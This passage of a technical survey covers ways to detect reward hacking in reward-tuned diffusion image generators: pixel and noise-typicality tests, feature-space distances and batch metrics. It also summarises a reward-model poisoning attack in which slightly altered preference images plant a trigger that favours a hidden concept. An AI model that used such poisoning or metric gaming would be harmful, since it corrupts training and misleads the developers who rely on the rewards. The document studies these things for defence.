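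Spectra of reward-tuned images are even scarcer. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) states that gradient-based noise optimisation, including the method of Tang and colleagues, often raises scores through high-frequency artifacts too faint to notice. If so, the power spectrum would be a promising detector, because it can pick up patterns that people miss. But the paper uses this claim to support a competing method that searches only low-frequency noise, so the claim needs an independent test on finished images.

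### When the statistic is the reward

A statistic stops working as a detector once a generator is optimising for it. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, provided an early demonstration with JPEG compression. Black and colleagues had already rewarded file size, which has no usable gradient. Clark and colleagues wanted one, so they wrote a differentiable version of JPEG and measured how much an image changes when it goes through compression at a fixed ratio of 4 to 1. With $c$ for compression, $d$ for decompression and $x_0$ for the image, the reward for compressible images was

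$$r(x_0) = -\lVert x_0 - d(c(x_0))\rVert^2$$

Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned to produce plain backgrounds and smooth subjects when it was rewarded for images that survive compression well. Reversing the sign of the reward led it to fill subjects and backgrounds with fine detail. Further optimisation could give the images strong high-frequency texture and make them lose semantic information. One example shows an octopus with more than eight arms.

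Total variation, the spectrum and file size should all be extreme in this case, but a one-sided test can still miss it. Suppose a developer rewards detail because blurry images have a small JPEG size. The ruined images would all pass a detector that flags only small files, and they would also pass a check on whether file size had improved. The two-sided test would still flag them, provided that its reference set came from the base model and not from a later stage of training.

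Learned quality metrics can have the same problem. *RFSR* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trained generators that turn low-resolution images into sharp ones, using CLIP-IQA as one of the rewards. CLIP-IQA is a quality metric derived from CLIP that needs no reference image. With more training, CLIP-IQA scores rose while the images became stylised and developed strange lines. To limit this, *RFSR* added a penalty that kept the style of the output close to that of the original generator. A developer who wants to use NIQE or CLIP-IQA as a detector should therefore leave it out of the training reward and avoid using its score to choose between many training runs, because that is a weaker form of the same optimisation.

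### False alarms and missed artifacts

Many acceptable images have extreme statistics. A neon sign is highly saturated, a line drawing on white paper has mostly clipped pixels, and a night scene is dark. Comparing each image with base-model images for the same prompt removes much of this problem, because the reference images for a neon prompt are also saturated. The comparison doesn't help when the prompt leaves the style open and the optimised generator produces an unusual but attractive one. Such an image is off-distribution, and judging whether it is bad requires a person or an independent quality measure.

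Sampler settings can also shift the statistics, even without reward optimisation. *PDMD* measured Wan2.1 at the usual 50 steps and at only 4. The ratio of chroma to lightness rose from 0.587 at 50 steps to 1.233 at 4, while chroma rose by only 28%, which suggests that much of the increase in the ratio came from darker frames. Strong guidance also causes oversaturation. The reference images must therefore use the same number of steps, guidance strength and resolution as the images under test, or the detector will flag differences in these settings.

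Each generator also has its own normal spectrum. *Frequency-Aware Flow Matching for High-Quality Image Generation* (2026) found that SiT, a flow model with no reward tuning, tends to blur fine detail slightly and makes its largest errors at high frequencies. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) cites earlier work in which diffusion generators often shifted towards high frequencies. A detector that used photographs as its reference set could flag ordinary images from either kind of generator.

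Part of this signature may come from the decoder that turns latents into pixels. If the decoder leaves a faint regular pattern, every image from that generator contains it. Comparing the images with a reference set from the base model cancels this effect unless the developer has replaced or retrained the decoder. Developers often keep the same decoder. Clark and colleagues, for example, trained only the denoising network.

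Resizing or recompressing an image after generation may make a noisy hacked image look normal to a detector, or a good image look blurred or blocky. Shrinking an image to a quarter of its width averages blocks of 16 pixels, which cuts the standard deviation of independent pixel noise to a quarter. JPEG compression at low quality also removes fine detail, and can add visible edges between its 8 by 8 blocks. Published tests on reward-tuned images don't seem to cover these effects, so it is safest to compute the statistics on the generator's original output. If only processed copies exist, the reference images should go through the same resizing and compression.

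Structural artifacts remain the largest gap in what these statistics can detect. An extra finger covering 60 by 60 pixels takes up 0.34% of a 1,024 by 1,024 image. Even if its saturation differed from the surroundings by 0.3, the image's mean saturation would change by only 0.001. *ReGain* makes local changes easier to detect by computing its colour statistics only on the main subject, which covers 43% of the frame on average. This could help with noise or garish colour confined to a face, but it would help little with the extra finger, because its skin colour, texture and edges are ordinary.

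## Statistical tests on the input noise

The sampler draws every number in the input noise from the same Gaussian distribution, so the statistics of ordinary noise follow from theory. A test on the noise therefore needs no reference set, unlike a test on a finished image, because nobody can write down in advance what ordinary pictures of a lighthouse look like. If a developer raises an image's reward by changing its noise, a test can compare the changed noise with the statistics expected from theory. The test takes almost no compute, and the developer can run it before generating the image.

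### Ordinary noise and the all-zero vector

For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the starting noise in Stable Diffusion 1.5 consists of 16,384 numbers, in four channels of 64 by 64. Averages over all these numbers are nearly fixed, even though each number is unpredictable. The average of $n$ independent standard Gaussian numbers has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.008 here. The average of their squares has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.011. An optimiser that moves all the numbers slightly in the same direction can push such an average many standard deviations from its mean without making any single number look odd.

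Tang and colleagues argue that unusual noise is a major cause of off-distribution images. Developers train the network on Gaussian noise, so it can make large errors on noise that Gaussian sampling would almost never produce. The sampler then turns these errors into an image the base model would not otherwise make.

Probability density is a poor guide to which noise is unusual. The density of a noise vector is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert z\rVert^2/2)$, where $\lVert z\rVert$ is its length, so it is highest when all the numbers are zero. However, there are vastly more vectors at greater lengths. The probability density of the length $r$ is proportional to

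$$r^{\,n-1}e^{-r^2/2}$$

which peaks at $\sqrt{n-1}$, or about 128 for 16,384 numbers. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7. The chance of drawing a vector shorter than 64 is less than 1 in $10^{2000}$.

The all-zero vector therefore has the highest density, but it is not typical. When Tang and colleagues gave it to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "black duck", the image contained nothing recognisable. A detector that used density would rate this input as the most ordinary. A useful detector has to check whether the averages are close to their expected values.

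### How the indicator P(z) works

Tang and colleagues combine two such checks in an indicator with the name $P(z)$. To compute it for a noise vector $z$ of $n$ numbers:

1. Split $z$ into $m$ subvectors $z_1,\dots,z_m$ of $k$ numbers each, so that $n = mk$.
2. Average the subvectors and take the length of the result, $M_1 = \big\lVert \tfrac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i \big\rVert$. For ordinary noise it is close to 0.
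3. Compute the covariance error, $M_2 = \big\lVert \tfrac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i z_i^{\top} - I_k \big\rVert$. The matrix $\tfrac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i z_i^{\top}$ has variances on its diagonal and covariances elsewhere. For ordinary noise it is close to the identity matrix $I_k$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The norm is the largest factor by which the difference between the two matrices stretches any vector.
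4. Convert $M_1$ and $M_2$ into upper bounds on the probability that ordinary noise would give values so large:

$$p_1(M) = \min\Big\{2\exp\Big(-\frac{mM^2}{2k}\Big),\ 1\Big\}$$

$$p_2(M) = \min\Big\{2\exp\Big(-\frac{m}{2}\max\big\{\sqrt{1+M}-1-\sqrt{k/m},\ 0\big\}^2\Big),\ 1\Big\}$$

5. Shuffle the $n$ numbers at random and repeat steps 1 to 4. Do this for 100 shuffles and take the smallest bound found:

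$$P(z) = \min_{\text{shuffles }\Pi}\ \min\big\{p_1(M_1(\Pi z)),\ p_2(M_2(\Pi z))\big\}$$

In the paper, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the larger of the exponential and 1. This must be a misprint, because neither bound could then fall below 1, so the formulas above use the smaller of the two.

The following table shows four worked cases with $n = 16{,}384$, $k = 2$ and $m = 8{,}192$. The calculations use a single split into pairs and leave out the small random errors in $M_1$ and $M_2$.

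| Noise vector | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $p_1$ | $p_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 added to every number | 0.071 | 0.005 | 0.00007 | 1 |
| Every number multiplied by 1.05 | 0 | 0.103 | 1 | 0.016 |
| All zeros | 0 | 1 | 1 | less than $10^{-282}$ |

Adding 0.05 to every number makes the average pair (0.05, 0.05), whose length is $0.05\sqrt{2} \approx 0.071$. The bound is then $2\exp(-8192 \times 0.005/4) = 2e^{-10.24}$, or about 7 in 100,000. The variance hardly changes, so the covariance check does not detect the shift. For the all-zero vector, the average is exactly right and only the covariance check fails. $P(z)$ rejects this vector because it takes the minimum of the two bounds. Tang and colleagues write at one point that noise is improbable if both bounds are low, but that rule would accept the all-zero vector.

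The subvectors have to be short. With $k = 128$, the 16,384 numbers make only 128 subvectors, and $\sqrt{k/m}$ equals 1. The bound $p_2$ then stays at 1 for every $M_2$ up to 3, so even the all-zero vector passes. With $k = 1$, there are no covariances to check. Tang and colleagues compared $k = 1$, 2, 10 and 100 while optimising for dark images. They found that 2 and 10 worked better than 1 and that 100 worked poorly, and they recommend $k = 2$.

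The bounds are also loose. For $k = 2$, the exact probability of an $M_1$ of 0.071 or more is $e^{-20.48}$, about 1 in 800 million, while the bound gives 1 in 14,000. Multiplying every number by 1.05 moves the average square by about nine standard deviations, but the bound on the probability of a shift that large is still 1.6%.

$P(z)$ is the smallest of 200 bounds, so it is not a probability. For ordinary noise, it is typically about a quarter. A threshold of 0.01 on $P(z)$ therefore doesn't mean a false-positive rate of 1%. A developer can find the right threshold by ranking, as with pixel statistics. This involves drawing 999 fresh noise vectors, computing $P(z)$ for each, and seeing where the suspect vector falls among them. It takes little time because it needs no images. Ranking also works directly on $M_1$ and $M_2$, which avoids the loose bounds.

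### What happened when Tang and colleagues optimised the noise

Tang and colleagues extended the black-duck example to other black animals, and added the reverse case, with darkness as the reward and prompts for white animals. They ran 1,000 random seeds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with and without a penalty for improbable noise. With the penalty, the objective was

$$r(M_\theta(z)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\Pi}\big[\log p_1(M_1(\Pi z)) + \log p_2(M_2(\Pi z))\big]$$

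where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty averages over shuffles instead of taking the minimum, because an average is smoother to optimise.

They checked whether images still matched their prompts using the CLIP score and an image-text matching score from a multimodal language model. The penalty slowed the rise in reward a little, but the images matched their prompts much better throughout. $P(z)$ tended to fall when the two matching scores fell. In pairs of images with almost the same reward, the image made without the penalty was more likely to show an animal in the wrong colour.

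In the black duck example, $P(z)$ was close to zero after about 20 of the 50 steps, when the duck looked blue. The indicator therefore gave a warning before the change was complete, but one example does not show how early the warning usually comes.

Without a penalty, $P(z)$ fell much more slowly for Aesthetic Score, HPS and PickScore than for brightness, and Tang and colleagues reduced $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.1. They think $P(z)$ fell more slowly mainly because Aesthetic Score gives low scores to off-distribution images. When they optimised for Aesthetic Score, the penalty still stopped HPS and PickScore from falling, and it had no significant effect on speed.

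Another possible reason for the difference is that brightness is a property of the whole image. An optimiser might change it by shifting many noise values together, which $M_1$ detects. A preference reward can be higher for a certain composition or texture, and producing these may require a more complicated change to the noise that has little effect on its overall mean and variance. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

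The appendix has some simpler checks. In the toy example with the ring, $P(z)$ was high for points on the ring and near zero for points that optimisation had pushed off it. It was also near zero for the all-zero vector. Tang and colleagues also repeated a quarter-length noise vector four times to make a full-length one. The image was poor, and they report that $P(z)$ was low.

These results make $P(z)$ plausible as a detector but do not measure how well it detects. Its association with the matching scores comes from curves averaged over many seeds. Optimisation lowers all three quantities, so their averages would fall together even if $P(z)$ did not distinguish ruined images from good ones at the same step. Tang and colleagues did not publish an AUROC, which would require a value of $P(z)$ and a human judgement for each image.

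Noise that passes the tests can also produce unusually high rewards. With the penalty in place, optimisation raised the average Aesthetic Score from 5.37 to 8.59. Drawing ordinary samples for ten minutes and keeping the best reached only 6.53. Some of the optimisation gain may be real improvement, but a normal $P(z)$ does not mean that the base model would often produce the image.

### Checking moments and the spectrum

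A later test covers more properties of the noise. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) designed a penalty from two kinds of statistics whose values for Gaussian noise are known exactly.

The moments are the averages of the numbers, their squares, their cubes and so on. For a standard Gaussian, the first four are 0, 1, 0 and 3. With $\mu_n$ for the expected $n$-th moment and $D$ for the length of the vector, the penalty is

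$$\mathcal{L}_n = \Big|\,\Big|\tfrac{1}{D}\textstyle\sum_j x_j^n\Big|^{1/n} - \mu_n^{1/n}\Big|$$

Hwang and colleagues use only $n = 1$ and $n = 2$, which check the mean and the average square. For the vector with 0.05 added to every number, $\mathcal{L}_1$ is 0.05 and $\mathcal{L}_2$ is only about 0.001. For the all-zero vector, $\mathcal{L}_1$ is 0 and $\mathcal{L}_2$ is 1.

The other part uses the Fourier transform of the vector. After division by $\sqrt{D}$, the strength $r$ of almost every wave in Gaussian noise has the probability density $2re^{-r^2}$. Its mean is 0.886 and its standard deviation 0.46. A penalty that pushed every wave to its single most likely strength, 0.71, would remove this natural spread. It would repeat the mistake of the all-zero vector, because the most likely value for every part does not add up to a typical whole. Hwang and colleagues therefore average the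 strengths in random batches of 16 waves and penalise the distance of each batch average from a target of 0.875:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{power}} = \text{mean over batches of } \big|\text{average strength in the batch} - 0.875\big|$$

A batch average of Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 0.12, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{power}}$ is about 0.09 for such noise. A value near 0 means that the waves are too even, so a detector based on this formula should flag unusually low values as well as high ones. Hwang and colleagues warn that a low loss does not guarantee Gaussian noise.

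They tested the penalty on FLUX, whose latent has 65,536 numbers. In one test, they started from a checkerboard pattern instead of noise and minimised different penalties. Penalties based only on the length of the vector or the distribution of its values left the checkerboard in place even after 10,000 steps. The method of Tang and colleagues improved the noise but left visible structure and unnatural textures in the image. The new penalty produced a clean picture of a guitar in about a fiftieth of the time.

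Hwang and colleagues also optimised the noise for Aesthetic Score over 500 steps, and scored the images with two held-out rewards, HPSv2 and ImageReward. Without a penalty, Aesthetic Score rose while both held-out rewards fell steadily, and the images developed cartoon-like artifacts. With the new penalty, the images scored higher on all three rewards than with any other penalty. This is some evidence that unusual noise accompanies reward hacking even under a common learned reward. But the evidence comes from using the statistics as a penalty, and Hwang and colleagues don't report how well the statistics would flag individual images.

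### Shuffling hides the arrangement

Both methods randomly shuffle the numbers before testing them, because the order of independent Gaussian numbers should not matter. This is a serious drawback for detection, since the result can then depend only on the values and not on their original positions.

For example, sorting the numbers in an ordinary noise vector from smallest to largest gives a smooth ramp that Gaussian sampling would never produce, and the network would probably make a strange image from it. However, $P(z)$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{power}}$ could not distinguish the ramp from ordinary noise. A checkerboard of +1 and −1 also passes the tests of Hwang and colleagues, because its mean is 0, its average square is 1, and its shuffled spectrum is almost the same as that of Gaussian noise. Their penalty probably removed the checkerboard because each step used a new shuffle and new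 batches, which pushed the numbers in random directions until the pattern was gone. This randomness is useful in a penalty, but a detector that used only the loss value would have missed the pattern.

The result for the repeated vector is therefore puzzling. Each number has three other copies in the vector, but a random split produces only 1.5 pairs of identical numbers on average, far too few to change the covariance. Repetition also doubles the usual error in the mean, which can lower $P(z)$ somewhat but should not reliably produce a value near zero. A split that kept the original order and paired each number with its copy would easily reveal the repetition.

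The arrangement matters for the picture. Hwang and colleagues gave FLUX noise that had the right distribution of values but the wrong spectrum, and the image was visibly worse. A detector should therefore also test the noise in its original layout:

- It can test the mean of each latent channel. If an optimiser adds 0.05 to two channels and subtracts 0.05 from the other two, the overall mean stays at 0, but each channel's mean is 3.2 standard deviations from normal.
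- It can test the noise of each denoising step. With 50 steps of fresh noise, the full vector has about 836,000 numbers. Adding 0.05 to the starting noise alone moves the overall mean by just 0.9 standard deviations, but it moves the mean of the starting noise by 6.4.
- It can test each band of spatial frequencies, using a two-dimensional Fourier transform of each channel. Gaussian noise has a flat spectrum, so the expected power in every band is known without fitting a slope as for finished images.

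These checks follow from the theory of Gaussian noise, but there seem to be no published results for them on reward-hacked images. Running more checks also produces more false alarms. The correction for several pixel statistics works here too. It ranks the smallest p-value against the smallest p-value of each reference sample.

### Does closeness in noise space matter?

*MIRA* argues that no constraint on the noise can prevent reward hacking. Its Proposition 1 states that two noise vectors can be close together while the image distributions they lead to are far apart. It illustrates this with tiny changes to the starting noise that produce clearly different images for the same prompt. It concludes that a developer has to constrain the images directly, which *MIRA* does with a measure of drift in image space.

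The proposition is about the distance between the optimised noise and the noise from which optimisation started. *MIRA* describes the earlier work as limiting the size of the noise updates, but $P(z)$ does not measure this distance. Two independent Gaussian samples of 16,384 numbers are typically about 181 apart, even though both are ordinary. Adding 0.05 to every number in a sample moves it by only 6.4, but makes it extremely unlikely as a Gaussian sample.

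A small change in the noise can produce a very different image, but this is not a problem for $P(z)$ either. If the new noise is as typical as the old, the new image may be another normal sample from the base model. Proposition 1 therefore refutes the idea that staying close to the starting noise is safe, but it does not refute the test of typicality.

A better objection is that a few averages describe very little of a vector with thousands of numbers. Suppose the base model produces a certain malformed image once in a billion samples. The noise that produces it would usually have a typical mean, variance and spectrum, because it was drawn at random. Random sampling would hardly ever find this noise, but an optimiser might, and the test would then pass an image that is off-distribution for its prompt. The optimiser could also find noise that passes all the chosen tests but would fail others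 that nobody has thought of.

The experiments in *MIRA* support this worry. *MIRA* compares its method with the noise optimisation of Tang and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Despite the penalty on the noise, Tang and colleagues' method sometimes produced unnatural textures and lighting, and an image optimised for darkness became almost completely black and no longer showed the white cat from the prompt. When optimised for Aesthetic Score, its images were also much further than *MIRA*'s from a batch of 900 base-model images, with a distance between image sets of 0.281 against 0.063. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred *MIRA*'s images in 80% of comparisons. On the larger model SDXL, with HPSv2 as the reward, the figure was only 56%.

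These results come from researchers promoting a competing method. They do not include values of $P(z)$, so it is unclear whether the noise behind the bad images would have passed the test or whether the penalty was too weak. In either case, adding a penalty to the objective did not guarantee good images.

As with pixel statistics, a developer who uses $P(z)$ in the objective should not also use it as the detector. A test on the noise in its original layout would be a better check, because optimising statistics of the shuffled noise does not push the noise to pass that test.

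### Do exploits depend on high-frequency noise?

*Spectral Evolution Search* claims that gradient-based noise optimisation exploits high frequencies, to which reward models are oversensitive. However, its main finding is that high-frequency changes to the starting noise barely alter the image. If both are true, a noise test should concentrate on the high frequencies, even though they seem to have little influence on the image.

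The main finding has a theoretical explanation. During sampling, a change to the starting noise shrinks along with the noise until the network can distinguish image content at that frequency. Image content is strongest at low frequencies, so the network recovers broad shapes early and fine detail late. High-frequency changes therefore shrink for longer. If the power of ordinary latents falls with frequency $f$ as $f^{-\beta}$, the analysis predicts that the effect $G$ of a small change falls as

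$$G(f) \propto f^{-\beta/2}$$

For SDXL's latents, the measured $\beta$ was 1.29. Doubling the frequency should then reduce the effect by 36%, and multiplying it by 16 should reduce the effect to about a sixth. To test this, the researchers added changes of equal size to eight frequency bands of SDXL's starting noise. Averaged over 100 prompts, the effect fell steadily with frequency and closely followed a power law.

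In another experiment, a gradient-free search for noise with a high Aesthetic Score reached 5.84 when limited to high frequencies and 6.49 when limited to low frequencies. SDXL scored about 5.2 without a search. High-frequency noise can therefore affect the reward, though inefficiently.

The claim and the finding could both hold for at least two reasons. First, a reward model might react strongly to changes that people can hardly see, as networks do with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead them. Second, the finding covers only the starting noise, while Tang and colleagues also optimise the fresh noise at every step. By the same theory, noise that enters late has less time to shrink, so it should have more influence on fine detail. The high-frequency part of the late noise would then be the most promising place to look for an exploit.

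However, the evidence for the claim is thin. It consists of a few SDXL images optimised for PickScore over 30 steps. In one of them, the score rose from 22.85 to 26.64. *Spectral Evolution Search* calls the artifacts imperceptible in one place and describes severe image collapse in another. It doesn't report the spectrum of the optimised noise or of the images. It tested its own method on held-out rewards, with good results, but didn't include the method of Tang and colleagues in that comparison. High-frequency artifacts in an image also need not come from high-frequency noise, because the network can create fine texture from a broad pattern.

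A detector that checked only high frequencies could miss low-frequency optimisation, such as that in *Spectral Evolution Search*. By default, its method applies a wavelet transform, which separates broad patterns from fine detail, and then changes only one number in 256. For a vector of 16,384 numbers, that is 64. Suppose, for illustration, that the search sets each of these to 2 or −2. The squared length of the whole vector rises by 192, or about one standard deviation, so a test on the full vector would not flag it. But the squares of the 64 numbers add up to 256 instead of the expected 64, which is 17 standard deviations too high, so a test of each frequency band would flag the noise. Testing each band would also be a fair test of the claim about high frequencies.

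### When the weights changed instead

Most of the known exploits came from training the generator, and none of these tests can detect them. After DDPO, DanceGRPO or training with reward gradients, the sampler still draws ordinary Gaussian noise, but the changed weights turn it into oversaturated or malformed images. $P(z)$ has the same distribution as for the base model, so its AUROC for separating the trained model's images from the base model's is 0.5. Better statistics of the noise or larger samples cannot help, because training does not change the noise distribution.

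Selection leaves hardly more of a trace in the noise, because the winning image's noise is still one of the ordinary draws. The $np$ bound for selection implies that a test that flags one in 10,000 ordinary noise vectors can flag at most 1% of best-of-100 winners, whatever their images look like.

The tests also need the noise itself. A developer who runs the optimisation can store it, but someone with only the finished image would have to estimate it by running the sampler backwards, and errors in that estimate could look like signs of optimisation. Noise tests are therefore most useful inside a system that optimises noise for each image, where they take little compute and let the developer stop a run as soon as the noise becomes implausible.

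## Distance from ordinary images in features and likelihood

When training has changed a generator's weights, the input noise stays normal, so a detector has to examine the images. Pixel statistics reveal noise and garish colour but contain little information about what an image shows. Pictures of a lighthouse and a factory chimney can have the same saturation, sharpness and file size. A detector can take content into account by measuring how far an image is from ordinary images in a neural network's features, or by estimating how probable the image is under the base model.

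### Mahalanobis distance

A detector can use the embeddings of CLIP or another image encoder as features. CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, for example, produces 768 features per image. A single feature rarely has a clear meaning, but images with similar content and style usually have similar embeddings.

To measure how unusual a new image is, a developer computes the features of the reference images and takes their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an image with features $f$ is

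$$D^2(f) = (f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)$$

This is the distance that NIQE uses, but applied to learned features instead of statistics of neighbouring pixels. If the 768 features of ordinary images follow a Gaussian distribution, $D^2$ has a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times 768}\approx 39$. An image with $D^2 = 900$ is about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and about one ordinary image in 1,500 would score that high. A very low $D^2$ is also suspicious. An image whose features all equalled their mean values, giving $D^2 = 0$, would be as untypical as the all-zero noise vector.

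Adding up so many features can hide a large change in one direction. Aesthetic Score is a linear function of CLIP features, so raising it moves the embedding in a fixed direction. Tang and colleagues raised the average score from 5.37 to 8.59. Suppose the scores of reference images have a standard deviation of 0.5. The embedding would have moved 6.4 standard deviations in that direction. If nothing else changed, this would add only about 40 to $D^2$, which is one standard deviation of its normal variation.

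The covariance is also hard to estimate. For 768 features it has 295,296 separate entries, and with 768 or fewer reference images it has no inverse at all. With somewhat more images the inverse exists but is too large. For Gaussian features and $n$ reference images, the average $D^2$ of a new, perfectly ordinary image is

$$768\times\frac{n-1}{n-770}\times\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)$$

This gives 3,339 for 1,000 reference images, 832 for 10,000 and 774 for 100,000. A developer who used 1,000 images and a threshold of 900 would flag almost every image.

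The developer needs a separate set of ordinary images to find the threshold, because ranking the new image against the reference images used to estimate the covariance does not solve this problem. The average $D^2$ of those reference images is always just below 768, because $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ were fitted to them. With 1,000 reference images, every new image would look extremely anomalous by comparison.

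A few hundred images per prompt are enough to estimate the mean, but far too few to estimate the covariance. One solution is to subtract each prompt's mean from its images and then pool the images across prompts. With 100 images for each of 100 prompts, this gives 10,000 images for estimating a shared covariance. Each image is still compared with the mean for its prompt, so a white duck is compared with black ones if the prompt asked for a black duck. Another solution is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a simple one that has no correlations. Keeping only the 50 or so directions in which reference images vary most also works, but it discards the directions in which they hardly vary, where an exploit might be most visible.

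### Nearest neighbours and isolation forests

Mahalanobis distance treats ordinary images as a single cloud around the mean. Suppose half the reference images of a lighthouse show it by day and half by night, and one feature is about 3 by day and −3 by night. An image with the value 0 for that feature is at the mean, although no ordinary image has a value near 0.

The nearest-neighbour distance avoids this error. It is the distance from the new image to the $k$-th closest reference image:

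$$d_k(f) = \lVert f - f_{(k)}\rVert$$

This detector would give the image at 0 a high score because both clusters are far away, and it needs no covariance. With $k=1$, however, a single malformed image in the reference set can give similar malformed images low scores, so a slightly larger $k$, such as 5, is safer. The plain distance also gives most weight to the features that vary most, whether or not they matter for quality.

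An isolation forest uses random splits instead of distances. Each tree takes a random sample of reference images, picks a feature at random, and divides the images at a random value of that feature. It repeats this within each part until every image is alone. Unusual images tend to end up alone after fewer splits. If $\bar h(f)$ is the average number of splits for the new image over all trees, its anomaly score is

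$$s(f) = 2^{-\bar h(f)/c(n)}$$

where $c(n)$ is the average number of splits for a sample of $n$ images. For 256 images, $c$ is about 10.2. An image that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes only 5 scores 0.71. Each split uses one feature, so the method is weak when every feature is normal on its own and only the combination is odd. With 768 features, most splits also fall on features that the exploit has not changed.

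### Sharing an encoder with the reward model

CLIP is a convenient encoder, but many reward models are built on it, so a CLIP-based detector may miss the same things as the reward model. A detector that shrinks images first, as HPSv2.1 does, will probably miss fine noise too. The problem is worse when an image gets a high reward because the encoder gives it nearly the same features as a good image, since a detector using that encoder would also treat it as good. An encoder with different training, such as DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions, is less likely to make the same mistakes.

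A test by Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) in *The Alignment Illusion* suggests that this worry is justified, although they were looking for poisoned training data, not exploited outputs. They studied an attacker who corrupts a reward model by submitting pairs of images for people to compare. The attacker picks a trigger, such as "fruit", and a concept, such as strawberries. One image in each pair is a good picture of fruit without strawberries, and the attacker changes its colour values by at most 8 levels out of 255 to bring its embedding close to that of a strawberry picture. The other image is worse, so people choose the altered one, and the reward model learns to favour strawberries. In a blind check, annotators flagged only one of 120 altered images as anomalous.

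Duan and colleagues then tried to find the poisoned pairs with six detectors, setting the thresholds on clean pairs. Two used a reward model trained on clean data and flagged pairs in which the chosen image had an unusually low reward or an unusually small lead over the other image.

| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, chosen image | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
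| Isolation forest, chosen image | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Mahalanobis, difference between the two images | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation forest, difference between the two images | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Reward of the chosen image | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Reward lead over the other image | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

The Mahalanobis distance of the chosen image has a respectable AUROC but is of little practical use. In the main experiments, 2% of the pairs were poisoned. Among 10,000 such pairs, at a 5% false-positive rate, it would catch 48 of the 200 poisoned pairs and wrongly flag 490 clean ones. The AUROC may also be inflated. Duan and colleagues point out that the poisoned images came from Flux.1 and the clean ones from 18 generators, so the detector may partly have recognised the generator. The isolation forest did worse than guessing, tending to rate poisoned images as more ordinary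 than clean ones. The reward detectors caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs at a 5% false-positive rate.

These figures do not predict how well the detectors would find oversaturated or malformed images, because the attacker deliberately kept the images looking normal and reward optimisation does not. The embeddings also came from the encoder that the attack had targeted, and a picture with the embedding of a strawberry is not unusual among images for all kinds of prompts. A comparison with other images for the same prompt might have worked better. Still, reward gradients also move an embedding by changing pixels, so the result is a good reason to choose a different encoder for the detector.

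### Distances between batches

A generator that produces the same ordinary lighthouse 400 times passes every test that scores images one at a time. To detect the repetition, a developer has to compare the whole batch with a batch of reference images.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does this with 2,048 features from Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. It compares the means and covariances of the two batches:

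$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

For a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The repeated lighthouse shows the effect of the second term. Suppose the reference images have 768 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical image then has a $D^2$ of about 768. For the batch of copies, the distance includes about 768 from the shifted mean and another 768 because the copies don't vary.

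FID treats the features as Gaussian, so it misses differences that don't show up in their means and covariances. It is also too high for small batches, because errors in the estimated means and covariances look like real differences. Researchers therefore often use tens of thousands of images, but repeating this during training takes a lot of compute.

Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses the same features but does not fit a Gaussian. It is a form of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of images within each batch with the similarity between batches:

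$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are different images from one batch, $y$ and $y'$ are different images from the other, and the kernel $k$ measures how similar two feature vectors are. Suppose the average similarity is 0.80 within the optimised batch, 0.60 within the reference batch and 0.62 between them. The squared MMD is then $0.80+0.60-1.24=0.16$. The first term is high because the optimised images resemble each other more than ordinary images do.

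KID uses the kernel $(x^{\top}y/d+1)^3$, where $d$ is the number of features, so the distance depends only on averages of products of up to three features. Its usual estimate is right on average even for small batches, and can be slightly negative when the batches are alike.

CMMD replaces Inception features with CLIP embeddings and uses a Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. In principle this kernel can detect any difference between two distributions of embeddings, but the width $\sigma$ determines which differences affect the distance most. CLIP embeddings represent the content of varied prompts better than Inception features, but they bring back the problem of a shared encoder.

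None of these distances has a natural threshold. A developer can find one by randomly shuffling images between the two batches within each prompt many times and recomputing the distance after each shuffle. If the original distance is larger than 99% of the reshuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

FID also depends on the choice of prompts and reference set. Duan and colleagues compared their poisoned generators with 1,920 images from Flux, which is fewer images than Inception has features. On ordinary prompts, FID fell by 4.5% for SDXL and 2.1% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 after the poisoned training, as if the models had improved. Duan and colleagues think this happened because the preference data contained many Flux images, which drew the generators towards the reference set. On prompts with the trigger, FID rose by 21% for SDXL and 18% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, so a developer who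 monitored only ordinary prompts would have missed the attack. A reference set from the base model would measure drift more directly than images from another generator.

### Lost diversity

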